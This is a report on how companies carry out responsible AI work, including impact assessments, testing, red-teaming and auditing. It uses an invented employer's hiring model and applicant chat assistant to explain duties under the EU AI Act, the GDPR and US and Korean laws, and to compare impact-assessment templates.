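# Responsible AI Tools in Industry: Impact Assessment, Red-Teaming, Auditing and What Regulators Expect

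## Responsible AI work in companies: who does it, when and with what tools

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work an organisation does to find, reduce and account for harms that its AI systems may cause. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites harms that have already occurred: police in the United States wrongly arrested three men because of faulty face recognition, and a New York City chatbot encouraged businesses to break the law. The law now requires some RAI work, and companies do much of the rest because their customers want to know what they are buying.

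An RAI tool is software, a questionnaire, a checklist or a template that helps someone do a defined piece of this work. For example, a spreadsheet for comparing how often a model selects men and women is a tool because someone can fill it in, even though it does not settle what fairness is. A statement of principles such as "AI should be fair" does not count, because it leaves an engineer to work out what to do next.

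### The hiring case

The hiring case and its numbers are invented. A private employer active in the EU and New York City buys a model that ranks 4,000 job applicants a year. The employer also runs a chat assistant, built on a general-purpose language model, that answers applicants' questions in 50,000 conversations a year, or about 137 a day.

The two systems can harm people in different ways, so one method of checking is unlikely to catch both kinds of harm. If the ranking model places older applicants lower than it should, the pattern will appear only when someone compares hundreds of rankings. If the assistant gives an applicant a false deadline, the harm is done in one conversation, and the employer may never hear of it.

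### Four activities

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how, how badly, and what the company will do about it. Staff should preferably write it before release, while they can still easily change the system or drop it. For the ranking model, the affected people are the applicants, including those who never learn that a model ranked them.

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and measuring the outputs against a requirement set in advance. It suits problems that people can already identify and count. The employer could run last year's applications through the model and compare how often it ranks women and men near the top.

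Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix the failures. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has broadened from security flaws to include harmful, biased or misleading behaviour. A red-teamer testing the chat assistant might pose as a rejected applicant and press it to invent a reason for the rejection, or pose as a disabled applicant and see whether it discourages a request for extra time.

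An audit is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria by people who did not build the system. They can be staff from outside the product team (an internal audit) or people from outside the company (an external audit).

| Activity | Purpose | Usual timing | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipate harms and plan for them | Before release, with updates when the system or its use changes | Product team, with RAI and legal staff | Written account of affected people, possible harms and planned measures |
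| Testing | Measure problems already named | Development, release and live use | Developers or vendor; the buyer on its own data | Figures set against a requirement |
| Red-teaming | Find failures that nobody has listed | Before release and after large changes | Specialist team, outside experts or ordinary users | Record of attempts and of those that succeeded |
| Audit | Check claims against criteria | Usually once the system is in use | Internal audit or an outside firm | Findings on what meets the criteria and what falls short |

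Usage is looser than this table suggests. Park and colleagues class red-teaming as a form of auditing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) treats an audit as external scrutiny, which would exclude a company's own auditors. In the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, a "bias audit" is an assessment of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, which a product team could do on its own work. It seems best to reserve "audit" for checks by people who did not build the system, since readers of an audit report rely mostly on that independence.

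Timing is also more flexible than a short table can show. According to DSIT, companies can use impact assessments from the first scoping of a project to live operation, bias audits only from development onwards, and compliance audits (checks that a company followed its own rules or the law) at every stage, including the system's retirement.

### How one activity feeds the next

The impact assessment guides the other three. Suppose the employer's assessment lists two concerns: that the ranking model may disadvantage older applicants, and that the assistant may misinform people about their right to adjustments. Testers then know which age groups to compare, and the red team knows to probe the assistant's answers about adjustments. Without the assessment, testers tend to measure whatever is easiest with the data they have. They may check for differences by sex but not by disability, for example,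 because the employer records only applicants' sex.

After engineers fix a failure found by red-teaming, someone has to try the attack again, and repeat it after the next update of the underlying model. The four RAI practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed found a list of failures of limited use unless they could also see what the red team had covered and replay the attacks once engineers had changed the system. Microsoft's RAMPART system converts red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to the trade site SecurityBrief. If red-teaming reveals a failure that nobody had foreseen, staff also have to revise the impact assessment to include it.

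The auditor comes last and checks the work the others have done. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) recommended that developers look for bias through red-teaming and internal impact assessments, and that an outside body then test that work. The unit added that executives may take the internal work more seriously if they expect an outside audit. In the hiring case, an auditor could ask for the test data, recompute the employer's figures, and check whether the measures promised in the assessment exist. If the employer kept no records, the auditor can examine little except the system's present behaviour.

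### Who takes part

The product team builds or configures the system and knows most about how it works, so it usually drafts the impact assessment and runs the first tests. Responsible AI staff supply the method and review the drafts. Legal and compliance staff work out which duties apply and which records the company must keep. Internal auditors later check whether the teams did what they said they would. If the company bought the system, the vendor holds the training data and the code and may be unwilling to share either. Outside testers bring independence or knowledge that the company lacks.

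Very large companies can give each of these jobs to a different group. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a council of corporate vice presidents, quarterly oversight meetings under the company's president and its chief technology officer, and "champions" in the product groups who help engineers apply the internal rules. Product teams assess their own systems first. A central red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, alongside ten outside firms with general red-teaming skills. Another eight firms and government institutes covered severe risks such as biological weapons. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, as well as more than 450 "Sensitive Uses". That category includes uses with consequential effects on a person's legal status or life opportunities, so a hiring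 model would presumably qualify. This is Microsoft's own account, and the number of reviews doesn't show how often a review changed or stopped a product.

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), with more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories. Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance, a term that overlaps heavily with responsible AI. Half of the people doing this work sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and Fuelle and Sentinella found no clear best practice for where to put them.

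Privacy offices seem to be the most common choice to lead AI governance. *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, AdExchanger's interview with Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, cites newer IAPP research in which 67% of companies gave the privacy function primary responsibility. Casovan conceded that surveying privacy professionals introduces some bias, so the true share is probably lower. The IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties, a figure less exposed to that bias because it covers only the profession itself. Casovan also described assurance teams being pulled into AI work, which raises the question of how to train accountants and internal auditors to review an AI system.

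In the hiring case, realistically, only a few people would be involved. A privacy lawyer may have inherited the RAI role, and the recruitment department acts as the product team for a model it did not build. The vendor answers questions by email, and an outside tester comes in only if someone finds the budget. In IAPP research cited by AdExchanger, 48% of companies said their budget was insufficient for hiring governance staff.

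### A short history of the tools

The first widely known tools came from research on machine learning models that sort or score people. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) estimate how much each input, such as years of experience, contributed to a single prediction. From about 2018, researchers and large companies released fairness toolkits: Aequitas, IBM's AI Fairness 360, Google's What-If Tool and Microsoft's Fairlearn. Data scientists can use these to compare a model's results across groups, and some also include methods for changing the data or the model to narrow a gap.

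Documentation templates appeared around the same time. A datasheet records a dataset's collection method and suitable uses. A model card (2019) describes a trained model's intended use, performance and known risks. Questionnaires for whole projects followed, including a fairness checklist that Microsoft researchers designed with practitioners in 2020 and Microsoft's 2022 impact assessment guide.

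Generative models then changed what tools had to do. A hiring model returns scores that are easy to compare, but a chat assistant can return any text, so a tester has to produce thousands of varied prompts and decide whether each reply counts as a failure. PyRIT, a red-teaming framework that Microsoft published in 2024, automates part of this work. The newest tools are for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source framework that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests that a computer can run.

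Companies were slow to adopt the early toolkits. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found little familiarity with them before 2022 and regular use from about 2023, as specialised roles replaced improvised responsible AI work.

### What exists, and for whom

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had 939 responsible AI tools in its public catalogue at the end of July 2025, according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) by RAi UK, a national research programme. RAi UK saw little evidence that companies use any of these tools widely. It also observed that toolkits mostly cover how to deliver an AI system and seldom whether to use one.

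Kuehnert and colleagues give the most detailed picture of whom the tools are for. They searched two indexes of academic papers, Google Scholar and Scopus, with combinations of terms such as "responsible AI", "AI assurance" and "AI risk management". They took the top 100 results for each combination, then did the same with "machine learning" in place of "AI". This gave 1,313 papers after they removed duplicates. Five of these were reviews, including a survey of 390 audit tools, and the team added the tools listed in them. They then removed papers about applying AI, for instance to financial auditing, which left 416.

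The team then kept only concrete tools, such as code, questionnaires or detailed guides, whose makers had designed them for responsible AI and had made clear who should use them or at what stage. They excluded general exhortations and very narrow methods, such as those for one type of model at one stage. This left 226 tools, which they sorted by six roles and nine stages, from "value proposition" (deciding whether an AI system is worth having in a given case) to monitoring after release. Two of the researchers first labelled a small subset independently. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles, which is high enough to trust the broad pattern.

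Only 82 of the 226 tools, or 36.3%, came with evidence that their makers had validated them in any way. (The paper gives the remainder as 151, but its own percentage implies 144.) The breakdown by role and stage covers these 82, and one tool can count under several headings:

- **Roles:** 78.0% of the validated tools addressed developers and 53.7% designers, a group that includes product managers and compliance experts. The shares were 18.3% for organisational leaders, 11.0% for end-users and 9.8% for affected communities.
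- **Stages:** each of the five stages from data collection to validation had between 47.6% and 59.8%. Monitoring had 26.8%, deployment 23.2% and value proposition 17.1%.

Kuehnert and colleagues also list deployers among the neglected roles, by which they mean testers, auditors and system integrators. The EU AI Act instead applies the term to anyone who uses a system in their own work, as the employer in the hiring case does. For the stage figures, the team classified each tool by the stage it is about, so a model card counts under statistical modelling even though a buyer may read it years after release.

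The 36.3% is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. The criteria were generous in that a hypothetical case study or a test of the code was enough to count, and model cards qualified with two hypothetical cases. They were also strict, because the team considered only what a tool's makers had documented and did not credit studies that others ran later. The figure also combines usability, which is whether people can use a tool, with effectiveness, which is whether using it changes the system or the decisions made about it. A hypothetical case study provides little evidence of usability and almost none of effectiveness. On balance, the share of tools with real evidence of effectiveness is probably well below a third.

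The search favours public tools documented in English, so it mostly misses software that companies keep in-house, and it predates the agent tools of 2026. Neither limit seems likely to overturn the main finding that people who build models have far more tools to choose from than people who buy models or are affected by them.

That is awkward for the employer in the hiring case, which did not collect the training data or fit the ranking model. Its first decision was whether to rank applicants by machine at all, and only 17.1% of the validated tools (about 14) address that stage. Kuehnert and colleagues found only one validated tool that involves affected communities, such as applicants, this early. It is Microsoft's Community Jury, a procedure for hearing their views on a planned system.

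## Working out which legal duties apply

Before a company can tell which assessments and audits it owes, it has to know what AI systems it runs and what role the law gives it for each one. It can find out in five steps:

1. List the AI systems in use, including AI features inside software that the company bought for another reason.
2. Write down each system's purpose, whom it affects and where those people are.
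3. Decide whether the company is the provider or the deployer of each system.
4. Classify each system under every law that reaches it.
5. List the duties that follow, with the date on which each one starts.

Most of the detail here concerns the EU AI Act, which has the most elaborate classes and whose dates changed in July 2026.

### Systems, purposes and roles

In the hiring case, the list has two obvious entries, the ranking model and the chat assistant. A careful search may turn up a third, such as a general chatbot subscription that recruiters have started using to summarise CVs. Nobody bought it for hiring, so it's unlikely to appear in the recruitment department's records.

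The purpose needs precise wording because classification under the AI Act depends on it. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The employer therefore has to collect the vendor's documents and compare them with how recruiters use the system. A description such as "orders applicants by predicted suitability, so that recruiters read the highest-ranked first" is specific enough to classify, whereas "supports recruitment" is too vague.

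A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The vendor is the provider of the ranking model, and the employer, which only uses the model, is the deployer.

The employer's role is less obvious for the assistant. If the employer subscribed to a finished recruitment chatbot, it would again be a deployer. But if a contractor built the assistant for the employer on top of a general-purpose language model, and it runs on the careers page under the employer's name, the employer is the provider, because it had the system developed and put it into service as its own. The company behind the language model is the provider of the model only. The rest of the example assumes this second arrangement, since employers seem likely to overlook it.

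### Classifying a system under the EU AI Act

The easiest place to start is the strictest class, prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including emotion recognition in workplaces. If the vendor offered an add-on that scored applicants' emotions in video interviews, the employer would probably have to refuse it, however good the impact assessment was.

The next class is high-risk, and AI can fall into it in two ways. It qualifies if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to check the product. It can also qualify through its use, if that use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas including education, credit scoring and employment. The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a listed use, so the ranking model is high-risk.

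The European Commission considers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). A vendor is therefore unlikely to help its case by objecting that a recruiter decides in the end. *Employment Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the Commission's high-risk examples.

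The Act also has an exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants from their personal data is profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, a model that ranks applicants doesn't look like a borderline case.

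The assistant is not high-risk as long as it only answers questions about vacancies and procedure. It falls under the transparency duties in Article 50, which apply to certain kinds of system whether or not they are high-risk.

### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed tying the rules' start date to the availability of standards and guidance. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

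| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions and the duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026; new prohibitions on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
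| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Checklists written before the amendment may still show 2 August 2026 for hiring systems. Sources also give different dates for the amendment's passage. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. The amendment was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. A compliance file should use the Official Journal's dates and cite the regulation as that of 8 July 2026.

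The Act also has an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before its start date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the provider first sold that type and model, so a hiring model launched in early 2027 could go to a new customer in 2029 without triggering the duties if its design had stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

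Relying on this exemption would be risky for the employer, because vendors update models often and one significant redesign ends it. The employer can ask the vendor when it first put the model on the EU market and which design changes it plans.

### What the transparency duties cover

Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes an exception where this is obvious from the circumstances. A chat assistant with a human first name is not obviously a machine, and a one-line notice at the top of the chat is easy to add, so the employer has little reason to rely on the exception.

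Providers of generative systems must also mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The exceptions cover tools that only help with standard editing and tools that don't substantially change what the user put in. Neither exception covers an assistant that writes its own answers. The employer may be able to rely on marking built into the language model, but the supplier needs to confirm the marking in writing.

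Deployers also have transparency duties. They must tell people who are subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation that it is being used. They must label deepfakes, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Some uses authorised by law for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offer practical help with these duties.

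### What a deployer of a high-risk system must do

The consolidated text of the Act, which Eduverse reproduces in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, sets out the deployer's duties in Article 26. From 2 December 2027 the employer will have to:

- use the ranking model according to the vendor's instructions, and assign trained people with real authority to oversee it;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
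- monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and report this to the vendor and the authority;
- keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

If existing staff apply for internal posts through the same model, the employer must also inform them and their representatives before using the system. None of the duties in this list requires a private employer to commission an audit or write a general AI impact assessment.

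### Who owes which impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires only some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services such as health care, education or social housing, must carry one out for every listed high-risk use except critical infrastructure. Any deployer must also do so when it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

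For listed uses such as hiring, whether a deployer must carry out an Article 27 assessment depends on what kind of organisation it is. A private employer that provides no public service is therefore normally exempt, even though its hiring model is high-risk. A private hospital that ranks applicants for nursing posts probably does have to carry out the assessment.

Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Whoever decides why and how to process personal data must complete it before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. The GDPR's own examples include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them. Ranking 4,000 applicants a year very probably qualifies.

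It is less clear whether the assistant needs a DPIA. Its purpose is harmless, but in 50,000 conversations a year some applicants will mention a disability when they ask about adjustments. European data protection authorities count sensitive data and large scale among nine warning signs, and usually require a DPIA when two are present. The employer would be prudent to write one.

The two assessments partly overlap. A DPIA covers the risks of processing personal data and must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. An Article 27 assessment must state how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. The deployer must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

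The July amendment changed how the fundamental rights assessment relates to an existing DPIA. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page prints both versions of the wording. The assessment previously had to "complement" the DPIA, whereas the deployer may now cross-refer to the DPIA or copy in the relevant parts. This saves writing, but a deployer that must do both assessments still has to answer any fundamental rights questions the DPIA leaves out.

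The DPIA is the assessment that matters to the employer now, because the GDPR has applied since 2018, while Article 27 of the AI Act applies to listed uses only from December 2027. From then on, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require the employer to use the vendor's information about the system in any DPIA it carries out.

The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it hard to check whether a model disadvantages disabled applicants. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The article expressly creates no duty to test.

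### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company can start as a deployer and become a provider without noticing. Article 25 describes three ways this can happen with a high-risk system, and any of them could plausibly happen to the employer.

**Rebranding.** The employer puts its own name on the ranking model, perhaps to offer it to subsidiaries as an in-house product. A contract with the vendor can allocate the duties differently.

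A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements before release) and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Retraining the model on new data, such as the employer's own past hires, would probably count, while adjusting a setting that the vendor documented normally would not. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, was still preparing guidelines on this point.

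A new purpose can make a system high-risk. If recruiters ask the chat assistant to score applicants' answers and forward the best, the assistant then has a listed high-risk use, and whoever made the change becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The same could happen with the chatbot subscription that recruiters use for summaries.

A company that planned only to use a product takes on heavy duties if it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It needs a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity, CE marking and an entry in the EU database. The original provider must help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access for testing. The July amendment specified these forms of help and allowed fines for failing to provide them.

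However, the original provider does not have to give such help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a screening tool against the supplier's terms could have all the duties of a provider but lack the documents it needs to meet them. As a simple precaution, employers can require recruiters to get legal approval before they retrain, rename or repurpose any system on the list.

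### Colorado, California and South Korea

A list of legal duties needs a date because the duties can change. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that used high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the impact assessment requirement.

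The duties that remain in Colorado's AI law are mostly about informing people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a focus on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, notes that only the attorney general can enforce these rights and that many industries are exempt.

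The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general must issue detailed rules before that date, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A company hiring in Colorado should read those rules before it finalizes its notices.

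California, by contrast, kept a compulsory assessment. Under rules that the state's privacy agency finalised in September 2025, businesses above certain size thresholds must carry out a risk assessment before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. For processing that began before 2026, they have until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use the technology for these decisions must also notify people and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules require some businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits, but they do not require bias audits.

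California's rules on automated decisions cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands a model's ranking of applicants, weighs other information and has the authority to overrule the ranking, the rules probably don't cover the model. In the EU, the recruiter's role wouldn't change the model's classification. A company active in both places therefore needs to classify the model separately in each.

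South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Recruitment is among its "high-impact" uses, for which AI businesses must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records. Businesses need only make an effort to assess impacts on fundamental rights beforehand, but public bodies must give preference to products that have had such an assessment. The Act contains no general duty to commission an audit. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

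This report gives the Californian duties as they stood when the rules were finalised, and the Korean duties as they stood when the Act took effect. Both may have been amended since, so it is worth checking for changes before relying on a date. Colorado, for example, replaced its law before it applied.

### Voluntary frameworks

Two documents that are not laws often appear alongside these laws in compliance spreadsheets. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards agency. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is free, and there is no official certificate for following it.

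ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI work. Such a system includes AI risk and impact assessments, and an outside body can certify that an organisation conforms to the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation works, so it is not evidence that a particular hiring model treats applicants fairly.

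Either framework can help a company organise its duties, and a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract. Their legal weight varies by jurisdiction and can be lost when the law changes. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a company could have pointed to its use of either framework in its defence, but the replacement law no longer offers this option, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). In the EU, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a company meets the requirement it covers, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

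### The employer's list of duties

With both systems classified, the employer can write its list. As of December 2026 it would look roughly like this:

| System | Law | Employer's role | Main duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | GDPR | Decides on the processing | DPIA | Now |
| Ranking model | New York City's bias audit law | Employer using the tool | Yearly independent bias audit and notice to applicants | Now |
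| Ranking model | EU AI Act, high-risk | Deployer | Oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to applicants | 2 December 2027, unless the older-system exemption holds |
| Chat assistant | EU AI Act, transparency | Provider | Tell users that it is AI; mark its output | Now |
| Chat assistant | GDPR | Decides on the processing | DPIA, probably | Now |
| Both | EU AI Act, AI literacy | Deployer or provider | Support staff's understanding of the systems | Now |

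The duties in five of the six rows already apply, so the postponement gives the employer less relief than the headlines suggest. About 4,000 more people will apply for jobs before the high-risk duties begin. Until then, the DPIA is where the employer has to set out how the ranking model might affect applicants.

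## Carrying out an impact assessment

Impact assessments follow much the same steps whatever form a company uses. Staff screen the system to decide how much assessment it needs, describe it and its use, list the people it affects, and work out how it could harm them. They then rate the harms and choose measures to address them, and someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. The company reopens the assessment after certain events, such as a new use for the system.

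The employer in the hiring case must also complete a DPIA for its ranking model. The DPIA covers much of the same material as the impact assessment, so the employer can do the work once and draw most of the DPIA from that assessment.

### Four templates to start from

Few companies need to design a form from scratch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a free form made up mostly of open questions. The accompanying *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) adds prompts, group activities and a worked example about hospital beds. Microsoft wrote both for its own product teams, but a New Zealand government team used the form to assess a pilot chat assistant for government information. The completed assessment is public as *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*.

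ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually cited as ISO/IEC 42005, is an international standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It gives guidance on how to organise an assessment and what to document, and its annexes include a list of types of harm and an example template.

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) proposes a method for the assessment that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires of some deployers. He also intends the method for cases where Article 27 doesn't require an assessment.

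The fourth model is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate administrative decisions. The resulting score determines which safeguards the department must put in place.

| | Microsoft | ISO/IEC | Mantelero | Government of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Open questions | Guidance and example template | Method for experts | 106 questions with points |
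| Severity and likelihood | No fields for either | Each organisation sets its own scales | Rated in words for each right | Built into the points |
| Result | List of harms with first ideas for measures | Documented assessment | Risk level for each right, then measures | Score and one of four impact levels |
| When to repeat | Yearly, for new intended uses and before each release stage | When the use, system or surroundings change | When changes affect the risk or the measures | Before launch, on a schedule, and when functions or scope change |

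The best choice for the employer is probably Microsoft's form, with Mantelero's ratings and a column showing who is responsible for each measure. Canada's questionnaire is designed for public administration, and its scoring has weaknesses that matter a good deal to a company using a model bought from a supplier.

### Screening and describing the system

Screening uses a short set of questions to identify which systems need a full assessment. In its final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC allowed organisations to assess only high-risk systems, but advised them to document what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. Microsoft's form has three triggers for a Sensitive Use: an effect on legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. If a system meets any of these, the team reports it to the company's Office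 of Responsible AI.

The ranking model qualifies for a full assessment because the trigger on life opportunities explicitly includes employment. The assistant should get one too, even though its intended use looks harmless. Microsoft tells teams to apply the triggers to misuse as well as use, and it makes sense to consider failures too. A disabled applicant could miss out on a job if the assistant wrongly said that extra time was unavailable.

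A company should also ask at this point whether it needs AI at all. Mantelero asks this right after the description of the system and again at the end, when staff know the risks. Canada's questionnaire also requires departments to state whether they considered a process without automation and what would happen if they did not use the system. The employer can easily estimate the work involved in the alternative. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each of the 4,000 applications, reading them all takes about 333 hours a year, or roughly 42 working days, which is substantial but feasible.

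The next step is to describe the system's uses. Microsoft defines an intended use by who will use the system, for what purpose and in what setting. Teams first list every use they can think of, then sort the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. In the hospital example, a system predicts how long patients will stay. Allocating beds is an intended use. An insurer denying payment for days beyond the prediction would be an unsupported use, and staff hacking the system to change their shifts would be a misuse.

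The same exercise uncovers a possible problem in the hiring case. The vendor intends recruiters to read the highest-ranked applications first, but busy recruiters may never reach the bottom of the list, in which case a low ranking amounts to a rejection that nobody decided on.

An impact assessment is most useful before the design is fixed. Canadian departments complete their questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, to check that their answers still match what they built. Microsoft's teams need their approvals before development begins. The employer is already late, because it has bought the model and recruiters use it. It can still change how recruiters use the ranking, renegotiate with the vendor or stop using the model, but whoever made the purchase now has a reason to defend it.

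### Who is affected, and who gets a say

"Applicants" is too broad a group to be very useful in an assessment. Microsoft's guide has ten prompts for finding affected people, from users and the people a system evaluates to bystanders and communities. In the hospital example, the team lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery. Predictions are less accurate for emergency patients, whose medical history may be missing, and the staff treating them may be under more stress. The employer could likewise ask for whom the systems are likely to work worse, and list older applicants, disabled applicants and people with career gaps separately.

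Companies ask affected people for their views far less often than official guidance recommends. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, but excluded guidance written by companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving affected people to give them more power over decisions, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks better. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them about what happens in commercial projects.

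The survey showed that companies mostly involve the people who will use or buy the product. More than half of respondents (58%) had involved typical end-users. Only 11% had involved people who are affected by the system but do not use it, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Companies also tended to involve outsiders late, through tests of prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective with its users or the people it affects, and nearly all said management imposed it.

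Kallina and colleagues also found that respondents did not involve a group significantly more often when they expected their system to affect it. This is weak evidence about the public, since 4% of 130 is only about five respondents. The gaps between who is affected and who is involved are more convincing. The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 came from a paid research platform. Because the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, it probably attracted people who care about the subject, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

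Ordinary user testing of the employer's chat assistant would reach applicants, because they use it, but user testing of the ranking model would reach only recruiters. To hear from applicants about the ranking model, the employer has to seek them out, for instance by speaking to a few recent applicants, a disability organisation and the staff representatives. It should do this while the answers can still change how recruiters use the ranking.

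The survey also suggests that legal requirements might persuade companies to do more. Only 28% of respondents involved outsiders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, in which the company reports how it agreed the system's objective with the people affected.

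### Finding the harms

The most common weakness in a list of harms is vagueness. "The model may be biased" is true of nearly any model, and is too vague to test or fix. A usable entry names a group, an event and a consequence, and preferably a cause. Microsoft's hospital example includes a good one: low-income patients may have left hospital early in the past because they could not afford to stay, so the system may predict short stays for low-income patients even when they are seriously ill, and they may lose access to a bed.

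Teams reach this level of detail by taking one affected group at a time and working through the guide's prompts, which are tied to Microsoft's principles. One prompt, for example, is about how someone in the group might be harmed if nobody properly oversees the system. The results still depend on what the participants can imagine, so researchers have tried using language models to suggest harms.

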